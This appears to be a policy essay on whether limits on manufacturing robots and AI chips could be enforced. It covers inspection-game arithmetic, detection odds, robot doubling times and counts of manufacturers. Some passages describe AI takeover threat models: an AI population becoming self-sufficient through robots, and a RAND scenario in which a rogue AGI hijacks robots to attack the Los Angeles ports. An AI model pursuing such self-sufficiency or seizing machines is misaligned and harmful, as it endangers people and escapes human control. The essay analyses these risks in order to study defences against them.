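# Detecting the mass production of robots and computers: can limits on manufacture be enforced?

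## What limits on robots and computers are meant to do

A production control is a legal limit on how many units of a product anyone may make, who may make them, or what the product can do. States have long applied such limits to weapons and some chemicals. In the last two years, several groups of researchers have proposed similar limits for robots or for the computers that run artificial intelligence. They expect advanced AI to become more dangerous as it gains more computers to run on and more robots to control.

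The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed limits on both robots and computers in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. The goal, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. *AI 2040*, the post that announced the scenario, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the plan's terms. A consortium of countries would let production of robots and computing grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip designed for training or running AI models. Permits would be scarce and cost about $200,000 per robot. The limit on growth is still loose, since five years of fourfold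 growth would multiply production by 1,024.

### Caps, bans and licences

Enforcing any such limit requires monitoring, which means collecting information about what people are making, where, and in what quantity. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping to an agreed limit. A declared site is a factory or other facility that its owner or government has reported to the monitoring body. An undeclared site is one that they should have reported but did not. Inspectors have to check whether a declared site's records are accurate, but they have to find an undeclared site before they can check anything there. Plan A would confine AI-enabled industry to closely monitored special economic zones, so a robot factory anywhere else would be in breach because of its location alone.

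A limit on robots also needs a counting rule, a definition that settles which machines count against it, and existing definitions differ widely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the leading international robotics association's definition of a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes and with a degree of autonomy, that moves within its environment to perform tasks. The association expressly excludes drones and autonomous cars, but researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, include both when they count the world's robots. A cap of 80 million would therefore be reached much sooner under RAND's count than under the association's, and the LessWrong reviewer expects the definition to be one of the serious disputes in any negotiation.

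Production controls take several forms, and each requires different evidence. To enforce a cap on numbers, inspectors need a national total. Finding that one factory is within its quota is almost no help, because the excess may be coming from somewhere else. A single forbidden machine is enough to prove a breach of a ban on certain capabilities, but somebody has to examine the machine and its software, and the software may change after the machine leaves the factory. If manufacturers need a licence, inspectors have to establish who made the machines, because any output from an unlicensed maker is a violation, however small. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a limit of this last kind for computing. Only parties to the treaty could own or operate AI chips, or the means of making them, where unsupervised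 use could lead to superintelligence.

### Why anyone would limit robots

One argument starts from what AI systems still need people for. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Robots do most of the physical work in her account. At first they would only do maintenance, repairing the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. For the population to grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than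 not will within ten.

Cotra cares about the milestone because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy its own means of support. The research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* also treats self-sufficiency as a precondition of any lasting AI takeover. Cotra proposed the idea as a target for forecasters and did not use it to argue for a cap, but such an argument follows easily from it. If AI needs a large number of robot bodies before it can do without people, then limiting that number keeps it dependent for longer.

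Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, thinks the danger is much further away. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an exchange with Cotra, he gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes. Six years before the exchange, he wrote about a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well, and they are still not everywhere. He says humanoid robots have poor hands, short battery life and parts that wear out, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or more affordable, repairable machines. Cotra replies that robots lack good "brains" more than good bodies, and that software could improve quickly. Both would watch the number of humanoids produced, and Lee says a rapid rise, even in mediocre ones, would be a sign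 that he was wrong.

Neither of them knows how many robots self-sufficiency would take. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If that is roughly right, Plan A's allowance of 80 million robots for the United States alone is far more than self-sufficiency would take, and the cap would slow the approach to it without preventing it. A cap also does nothing about dangers that require few robots. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI would develop small self-replicating machines based on biology. According to the research note, a robotic system able to run a biological laboratory on its own might be catastrophic long before anyone had built a robot army.

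In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry that a single software update or hack could put millions of robots that people have bought and already trust under an enemy's control. The enemy might be a hostile state or a rogue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They sketch an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to nearby oil and gas tanks while other vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. The scenario depends on AGI, and they concede that experts disagree about when it will arrive. They set aside, as a separate problem, robots that a foreign army builds for its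 own use in war.

Their remedy is a pyramid with three layers. The base is safe design: software that tolerates damage and bugs, robots that move somewhere harmless when they fail, and human supervision at the critical points of hazardous work. The middle layer is security against both physical tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, which includes liability for manufacturers, mandatory standards, rules on use and, for the worst risks, bans. Some of their example rules directly address hijacking. One would let a robot receive software updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. Another would keep AGI out of robot controllers and rely on narrower AI built for navigation and the robot's task.

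Vermeer and colleagues say that governments could forbid civilian robots to carry weapons, and might need to forbid large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing. They would consider a ban on fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, where the benefits cannot justify the risk. They are most troubled by robots that combine mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model, but say only that such robots might need a ban in some sensitive settings, or careful regulation. If generally capable, AGI-enabled robots are also armed, they say that producing and selling them should be illegal in every civilian context, though armies might still have them.

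None of these measures caps the number of machines, although numbers are a large part of what alarms Vermeer and colleagues, who observe that robots in the United States will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them. They prefer to limit what each machine can do, and would have designers leave out any sensor, joint or processor that the job does not require. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is only a nuisance because it can do so little. But strength, mobility and dexterity are useful to owners for the same reasons they are useful to hijackers. They therefore warn that a government could impose few restrictions, if any, across the board without some economic cost.

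Another reason Plan A gives for capping robots is that plentiful robots could quickly rebuild chip factories if the agreement collapsed. The LessWrong reviewer considers this a small concern at first that grows with time, and would leave robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

### Why others would limit computers instead

Many people who worry about takeover would limit computing but not robots. A robot body is only as dangerous as whatever controls it, and developers need a lot of computing to create the most capable controllers, so a limit on computing acts earlier and also covers harms that don't involve robots. It also looks easier to enforce. AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier developers need thousands of them, and their supply chain has several bottlenecks, which is why MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*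 would have countries gather them into declared data centres. "Computers" in such proposals rarely means laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would affect consumer machines only if their production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level. Governments might then cap production or have the chips redesigned to be useless for training AI.

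### The case against any limit

The most obvious objection to limits is that they would reduce output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Halting such an economy's growth for one year would forgo as much output as it had produced the year before. Past gains from robots have been smaller. ITIF's *Robots and International Economic Development* (2021) credits investment in robots with 10% of the growth in output per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1993 and 2016, though those robots could do far less than the ones now under discussion.

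This counts more heavily against a freeze on robot production than against a looser cap. Plan A's scenario has American output growing by a little over 80% a year from 2033 with the restrictions in place. The LessWrong reviewer thinks 30 to 60% is more likely, and expects the robot cap to slow growth significantly. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, and both estimates give him some support.

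A cap on robots could also make labour shortages harder to relieve. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*, from an American think tank, presents robots as a way out of severe shortages. The example people raise most readily is care for ageing populations, since a cap might deny old people help that machines could have given. The evidence that humanoids can do this work is still thin. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) finds them promising for specialised roles in healthcare and industry, but lists cost, energy use, safety and poor training data among the obstacles. Vermeer and colleagues mention elder-care robots that lift people as an example of machines whose grip strength a regulator might limit. The benefits a cap would put at risk are therefore mostly in the future, but governments are already planning on them. Ticong's *Japan Wants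 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (2026) reports that Japan, which has one of the oldest populations in the world, wants 10 million AI-powered robots at work by that year. Its government seems unlikely to agree to a low cap.

The most damaging objection seems to be that some countries would not comply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even if some countries hold out against rapid industrial expansion, a few others would be enough to set it off. If a country starts with a tenth of the world's robots and doubles its stock every year while everyone else stands still, after four years it has more than all the others combined. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a leading country could outgrow the entire world this way, and why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in trying. A limit that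 only scrupulous countries observe could leave the world worse off than no limit. Unlike the loss of output, this risk shrinks if other countries can detect cheating early enough.

### What is in force today

There seems to be no law or treaty in force that caps how many robots anyone may make, though the only evidence is that the sources don't mention one. Vermeer and colleagues discuss the available legal tools at length without mentioning such a cap, and the LessWrong reviewer describes one as something states have yet to negotiate, but neither work is a survey of statutes. In August 2026 a county supervisor in California proposed permits for humanoid robots in places such as restaurants and shops, with emergency kill switches among the conditions, according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026). The permits would regulate where robots work,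 not their manufacture. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reports that China's planning agency warned in November 2025 of a bubble because too much money was going into humanoids, but the agency did not set a quota.

A cap would give manufacturers a reason to evade it. At Plan A's permit price, a manufacturer who secretly built 10,000 robots without permits would save about $2 billion. Vermeer and colleagues expect rogue makers to build forbidden machines deliberately, lawful makers to design around the wording of a ban, and inspectors to struggle with the number of robots. Whether any of these limits could work therefore depends on whether anyone could detect a violation, which the proposals tend to discuss only briefly.

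## How the chance of being caught decides whether a limit holds

A manufacturer tempted to build more robots than the law allows will consider what the extra robots are worth, how likely inspectors are to find them, and what would happen if they did. Since the 1960s, game theorists have modelled this kind of choice as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources plans how to check someone who may secretly break the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the first such models to work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms reduction treaties. By 2002, when Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, the models were also used in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

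The numbers of factories, inspections and hidden robots in the examples below are illustrations of the arithmetic, not estimates.

### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose a violation is worth G to the violator if nobody detects it, and costs L if somebody does. L is a net figure: the fines, confiscated stock and lost business, less anything the violator gets to keep. If p is the probability of detection, the violator can expect to gain (1 − p)G − pL. That is negative, and obeying the rule is the better choice, only when

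p > G / (G + L).

The detection probability has to exceed 20% if L is four times G, 50% if L equals G, and 80% if L is a quarter of G.

The manufacturer in the earlier example saves about $2 billion on permits for 10,000 robots. A 20% chance of detection would deter it only if detection cost it more than $8 billion, and many robot companies don't have $8 billion to lose. A company with only $500 million at stake would be deterred only if the chance of detection were above 80%. Heavier fines can't make up for a low chance of detection, because a fine that bankrupts the company already takes everything it has, but prison sentences for managers might.

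The inequality also assumes that the violator cares only about the average outcome and judges p correctly. A cautious manager will obey at a lower p than the inequality requires, and no value of p will deter a manager who is sure of not being caught.

For governments, G may be very large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state could spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. A state that expects a secret robot industry to give it a decisive military lead may not care much about a penalty that would ruin a company.

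Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a version with two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 2.5 before monitoring costs. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival finds out in time, it gets 1.0, because both are then racing again. Here G is 0.7 and L is 1.5, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter cheating. This probability is so low because an open race is much worse for both countries than the pause. Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the model, and says that no evidence guides two of the values behind them.

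At that 32% threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. That threshold is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it is poor protection against one that has miscalculated or is desperate. By Gan's formula, cutting the success rate to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than four times the most that either country in the example would be willing to pay for. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) says the inspector aims first to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

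### Visiting a sample of the declared factories

Suppose a country has 5,000 declared robot factories, and its inspectors visit 250 of them a year, picked at random. A factory that is breaking the rules then has a 5% chance of a visit each year and about a 40% chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If 20 factories are breaking the rules, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them within a year is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

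Inspectors can visit a violator and find nothing, because someone may have removed the extra robots the day before or forged the production records. If inspectors detect only half of the violations at the sites they visit, a single violator's risk of being caught falls to 2.5% a year and 22% over ten years. The chance of catching at least one of the 20 violators within a year falls to 40%.

By the inequality, these figures provide weak deterrence. An annual detection probability of 5% deters a factory only if the penalty is more than 19 times its gain from a year of cheating, and a probability of 2.5% requires a penalty more than 39 times the gain. A probability of 20% is enough when L is four times G, but to reach it inspectors would have to make 1,000 visits a year that catch every violation, or 2,000 that catch half.

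The risk also depends on who is behind the violations. Twenty independent owners each face a 5% risk of inspection within the year, regardless of what the others do. A government that secretly orders 20 factories to overproduce faces a 64% risk that inspectors will visit at least one of them in that time, and a single discovery could expose the whole scheme. The government could reduce its risk to 5% by concentrating the extra production in one factory, but a large excess at one site is harder to explain away than small excesses at 20.

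The visits have to be unpredictable. *Inspection and crime prevention* notes that an inspection game typically has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side does best by choosing partly at random. If the inspectors followed a known timetable, factories could cheat between visits. If they were always present, nobody would cheat, but there would soon be pressure to send them home to save money, and then factories would have a reason to cheat again.

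Even if inspectors visited all 5,000 declared factories every year and detected every violation there, those visits would not find a factory missing from the list. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verification system's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. If inspectors would detect 90% of violations at declared sites but only 5% at undeclared ones, the system's detection probability is about 5%.

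This rule ignores small violations spread over several parts of the system, and it assumes that cheating costs about the same everywhere. A secret factory is probably much more expensive than an extra night shift at a declared one, so inspecting declared sites is useful even if it only pushes violators to build secret ones. But the rule does imply that spending more on the strongest part of a system may add almost nothing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals to control AI chips and saw this imbalance, with more attention given to preventing violations inside monitored facilities than to finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden facilities to become unworkable first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

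### False alarms

Inspectors would usually choose at least some of their visits using a test, such as comparing each factory's electricity use with the output it reports. Any such test wrongly flags some honest factories and misses some dishonest ones.

Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 factories are breaking the rules, and that the test flags 90% of them but also 5% of the honest ones. It flags 45 violators and about 248 honest factories, so only about 15% of the flags are right. The share is this low because honest factories outnumber violators by 99 to one, not because the test is especially bad. If deterrence worked better and only five factories were cheating, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

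The test is still useful for deciding which factories to visit. If inspectors made all 250 visits to flagged factories, they could expect to reach about 38 of the 50 violators, compared with two or three if they chose at random. They would need to keep some random visits, because otherwise a violator who had learned how to pass the test would face no risk of being inspected.

A flag is a much worse basis for punishment. Fining every flagged factory would punish 248 honest ones. It would also weaken deterrence, because honest owners would have a 5% chance of the same fine and so less reason to stay honest. A false accusation between governments could be even worse, because the accused government may conclude that the other is looking for an excuse to leave the agreement.

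Inspectors can make their flags more reliable by running a second test on the flagged factories. If it had the same error rates as the first, about 41 violators and 12 honest factories would remain flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. An honest factory with old, inefficient machinery will use too much electricity and also give off too much heat, so a heat test adds little to an electricity test. A visit or an informant would be a better second test.

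### Detecting a violation in time

Inspectors can have a good chance of finding a violation eventually and still find it too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a critical time within which inspectors must detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its aims. For most products, the critical time depends on how fast a factory can make them. Robots are unusual because they might help to build more robots, in which case the hidden stock could grow exponentially.

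If someone hides 1,000 robots and uses them to make more, ten doublings bring the stock to just over a million. This takes ten years if the stock doubles every year, and ten months if it doubles every month. The table shows how much the doubling time matters when the chance of detection is 5% a year.

| Doubling time | Time to reach about a million | Chance of detection by then, at 5% a year | Annual chance needed for 90% detection by then | Growth of the stock during a six-month response |
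|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 64% | 11% | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 years | 40% | 21% | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 5 years | 23% | 37% | 2 times |
| 1 month | 10 months | 4% | 94% | 64 times |

In reality the chance of detection should rise with each doubling, because a million robots need far more space, electricity and parts than a thousand do. But later detection leaves less time to act. The last doubling produces half the robots, and inspectors who discover the scheme just before it starts have a year to act if the robots double every year, or a month if they double every month.

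A million is an arbitrary threshold. It is little more than 1% of Plan A's cap of 80 million for the United States. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, that inspectors don't need to track every AI chip, only a large enough majority that any secret data centre is small compared with the rest. The same argument works for robots only if the secret stock doesn't grow faster than the legal one. A hidden million would equal the whole American cap after a little over six doublings.

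### How fast robots could build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, attempts an estimate. Forethought calls it a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The note assumes today's physical technology plus cheap AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies, which does not exist yet. The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years.

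Forethought's first method estimates how long factories would take to produce enough value to pay for as many again. A billion-dollar factory that adds a billion dollars of value each year could, in principle, pay for a second factory in one year. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. (The note gives both figures in billions, apparently by mistake.) Forethought thinks that slow factory construction would lengthen this a little. It ignores the cost of human labour, arguing that automated factories could make up for it by running day and night. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

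The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought thinks it would take longer, because anyone expanding that fast would have to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones, and would pay much more to do it quickly. These costs raise the estimate to one or two years, though cheap AI labour in robot construction might bring it back to about a year. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

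The note gives inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time, on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix that works it out. The appendix also mentions solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years when demand was strong. In the table above, increasing the doubling time from one year to two raises the chance of detection from 40% to 64%.

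Growth might also speed up. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. If the first doubling took a year and growth sped up this way, ten doublings would take about two years at the fast end of the range and seven and a half at the slow end. Forethought uses animals to estimate an upper limit on speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that robot numbers could eventually double in days or weeks. I would put little weight on doubling times that short for enforcement in the near future, since they depend on technology that nobody has designed.

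Other estimates fall in a similar range. Binder derives his yearly doubling from government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another, and finds that the doubling time stays well under two years when construction delays are included. He also expects total production to take several years to double the first time, because the machine tools for building robots are scarce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a doubling time of months possible if factory construction is not a bottleneck.

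All these figures are for whole economies, or at least whole industries. Forethought says that a single robot probably couldn't copy itself, and that replication would take a set of factories making parts for machines that make other machines. A hidden site with 1,000 robots would have no mines, smelters or chip plants. It might grow faster than the estimates suggest if it could secretly buy parts from the outside economy, but otherwise it would hardly grow at all. With present technology, the supply of parts therefore makes a monthly doubling look implausible for a small secret operation, and inspectors can watch that supply.

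### Converting car plants

A government that wanted many robots quickly could start with existing car factories rather than with 1,000 robots in a hidden building. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that robots probably need similar components and materials to cars, which the world already makes by the million. A wealthy company with superintelligent AI could buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them. Besides humanoids, he has in mind factory robots, autonomous vehicles, and mining and construction machines that could build further factories. People would do most of the work at first, with AI coaching unskilled workers through each step by phone. He compares the effort to a wartime economy.

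*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, supports part of this argument. It finds that fully refitting an American car assembly plant can take six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant of 3 million square feet in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. Conversion saves little time in China, where a new factory can be ready in six to nine months, but in the West a new factory usually takes two years or more.

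Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could produce about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, a plant the size of Ford's would make around 270,000 humanoids a year, and four of them would make more than a million. But the estimate is based on a discounted version of one manufacturer's target, and that manufacturer's factory currently makes a few hundred robots a year. Denain and Rivière also calculate that the world's present output of precision gearboxes would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, too few for those four plants.

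Wartime industries grew at different speeds. American tank production was already growing 2.57-fold a year before demand surged in the Second World War, and then grew 4.47-fold a year, but synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. If demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume ordinary engineers and managers throughout and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they don't test the fastest part of Kokotajlo's scenario. Their work does suggest that the first months would be spent refitting factories and finding parts.

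Those months give inspectors time to notice, because a car plant that stops delivering cars and takes in new machinery is hard to hide. Conversion therefore better suits a government that intends to break a limit openly and finish before anyone can respond. But if an agreement covers only robot factories, inspectors may have no right to enter a car plant until it has been converted. Honest manufacturers also refit their plants for new models, so watching for refits by satellite would produce many false alarms.

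### A ban without inspectors

A limit can exist without detection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

Governments are still discussing whether to change this. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (Stiefel and Essix, 2026) describes a working group that is nearing the end of a four-year process, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) records that the group's August 2026 session adopted only a brief procedural report, and that a seventh revision of its main draft was circulated the following week. The five remaining negotiating days are scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological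 Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026). A conference of the treaty's members is to consider the group's recommendations in 2027.

The treaty has still had some success. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American think tank CNAS, counts the modern bans on biological and chemical weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, although both have had violators. It says that few agreements have no violations, and that a partly successful one can still reduce harm. It adds that governments can check on each other informally through their intelligence services. A government that breaks a treaty without inspectors may therefore still risk being caught.

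The deterrence inequality suggests why this might work for biological weapons. If G is small, even a slight chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. CNAS finds that many successful limits apply to weapons that are not very effective, and traces the bans on chemical and biological weapons back to ancient prohibitions on poison. Robots are useful in almost every industry and in war, and no ancient taboo discourages making them. For weapons that states can develop in secret, CNAS says a formal verification system may be necessary. Limited inspection also makes it harder to know how well a ban is working, so the Convention's apparent success is uncertain.

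Calling detection a "precondition" is therefore too strong for limits in general. A state can pass a law or sign a treaty without any means of detecting violations, and many parties may comply. But a cap on robots seems to need some real chance of early detection, though not near certainty, because G is large and a violator might need only a few years.

### What happens after detection

If nobody responds to a violation, the violator keeps the gain whether or not inspectors find it. L then equals −G in the inequality, and no detection probability makes obeying the limit the better choice. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude penalties from their analysis and assess only whether inspectors could find or prevent a violation.

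The other parties must also be willing to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating can resume its own AI development or go on waiting. It will resume only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added development cost and risk of catastrophe. With Gan's numbers, the benefit is 1.2 and the combined cost and risk is 0.8, so the threat to resume is credible. If the benefit were smaller than the cost and risk, the rival would know the threat was empty, and better monitoring would not help. A limit on robots might face the same problem, because a government may not want to close a factory that employs thousands of its citizens, or to cut trade with a country that supplies most of its parts.

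The longer a pause lasts, the sooner a secret programme has to be caught. In Gan's model, both countries' AI stays at the same level during the pause, but the stock of computers keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The weaker country would need 12 months to overtake the stronger if it began at the start of the pause, and less than six if it began two years later. The monitoring needed to deter it more than doubles over the same period, and after about 19 months neither country would think the agreement worth the cost. That point comes at about 15 months if it takes one month to restart development after cheating is detected, and at about 11 if it takes two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

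Gan describes these dates as consequences of the chosen inputs, not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, since in the main example the stronger country still reaches the most advanced AI first. The same mechanism would probably apply to robots. Plan A allows production to grow as much as fourfold a year, so every year of compliance would leave each country with more factories it could switch to unlimited production, and give its rivals less time to stop it.

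## Who makes robots, and why their factories are hard to tell apart

People sometimes claim that thousands of firms around the world make robots, which is true under only some counting rules. If there are that many, inspectors would struggle even to list them.

### How many manufacturers there are

The nearest thing to a census of robot makers is *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association whose definition of a robot excludes drones and autonomous cars. The summary counts 944 makers of service robots, which do work other than manufacturing, such as carrying goods, cleaning and farming. Of these makers, 333 supply logistics robots. Four-fifths of the 944 have at most 500 employees, and many are still raising money or building prototypes, so fewer have a factory worth inspecting.

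IFR's count excludes system integrators, companies that buy a finished robot arm and add other components and software to suit a particular job. A law that treated integrators as manufacturers could easily bring the total into the thousands, but it would add little to a count of robots, because every arm an integrator buys was already made in a robot factory.

Industrial robots are mostly arms that weld, paint and move parts. A few Japanese and European groups, such as Fanuc, Yaskawa, ABB and KUKA, led the business for decades, and many Chinese companies have since entered it. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. To enforce a cap on production, a government would also need to know where the robots were built. Foreign suppliers provided about 159,000 of the 354,000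 robots that China installed that year, but a foreign supplier may build its robots in China or import them.

Service robots are far more numerous if the count includes household machines. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), but consumers bought about 20.1 million robots in 2024, nearly all for domestic tasks. Four years of sales at that rate would reach Plan A's cap of 80 million for the United States. A sensible rule would exclude robot vacuum cleaners, but it would then need a threshold for how capable a household robot must be to count.

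IFR's figures also depend on manufacturers choosing to answer its survey. The 2025 edition drew on a survey of 294 service robot suppliers (Electronic Specifier, *Professional service robot sales climb*), less than a third of the makers IFR knows about. That is enough to describe a market, but a company breaking a legal limit would presumably not respond.

One Chinese company, DJI, dominates the civilian drone market, but small drones are so easy to assemble that Ukraine alone has hundreds of makers. Self-driving cars are still rare. Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled about 3,000 of them in December 2025 over how they behaved around stopped school buses. But the world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, and if a software update could make an ordinary new car self-driving, the rule might have to cover most of the car industry.

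Some definitions are even broader. Stanford University's technology review defines a robot as an engineered physical entity that can sense itself or the world and physically affect that world. Taken literally, this would include a washing machine that weighs its load.

| Machines that the rule counts | Recent output | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 13,000 to 17,000 in 2025 | More than 140 in China, fewer elsewhere |
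| Industrial robots | Over 600,000 installed in 2025 | A few long-established groups and many newer Chinese firms |
| Service robots, including household ones | About 20 million in 2024 | At least 944 |
| Drones | Millions a year in Ukraine alone | Hundreds in Ukraine alone |
| All motor vehicles | About 90 million a year | Dozens of large groups |

A rule that covered only humanoids would require inspectors to watch perhaps 200 companies. Adding industrial and service robots would bring the number to somewhat more than a thousand, with some overlap between the categories. The number could plausibly reach the thousands only if the rule also covered drones or integrators.

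### Who makes the humanoids

General-purpose robots are mobile machines that can handle objects and do many kinds of physical work. Most of the concern about them is about humanoids. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers (Liu, *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*), and in late 2025 the Chinese planning agency put the number above 150. Very few of these companies make many robots. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that the top five shipped 86% of humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that all five are Chinese and that the top two, Agibot and Unitree, had 43% and 31% of the market.

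On those figures, the world's other makers together shipped about 3,100 humanoids in six months, an average of 22 each if there are 140 of them. Inspectors who visited only the five leading makers would see most of the industry's output, so humanoids look much easier to monitor than the number of makers suggests.

The Chinese government's total makes this less certain. An official of China's industry ministry said the country produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make more than 100,000 in the full year, according to Global Times (2026). Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the same six months. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according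 to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

Part of the gap may be robots that makers had built but not yet shipped. That can't explain all of it, because the head of another industry group also gave a figure above 40,000, and his was for shipments, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). The group did not disclose how it counted shipments.

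If the higher total is right, either the leading companies made many more robots than the research firms counted, or Agibot and Unitree made the roughly 16,700 that Counterpoint credits them with and other Chinese companies made more than 23,000. In the second case, the top two would have only about 40% of the market, and most humanoids would come from companies little known outside the industry. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown by company that would show which explanation is right, and inspectors would need one before deciding that inspecting five companies was enough.

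Counting is difficult even for one company that wants people to know its output. Liao reports from Unitree's share-listing prospectus that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. In January, the consultancy Omdia had estimated Unitree's shipments at 4,200 (CGTN, 2026), 24% below the company's own figure. By June, Fortune (2026) was citing an Omdia figure of more than 5,000. A limit on production would have to define when a robot counts. The safest choice is probably the moment it first works, since a maker can use robots that it never ships or sells.

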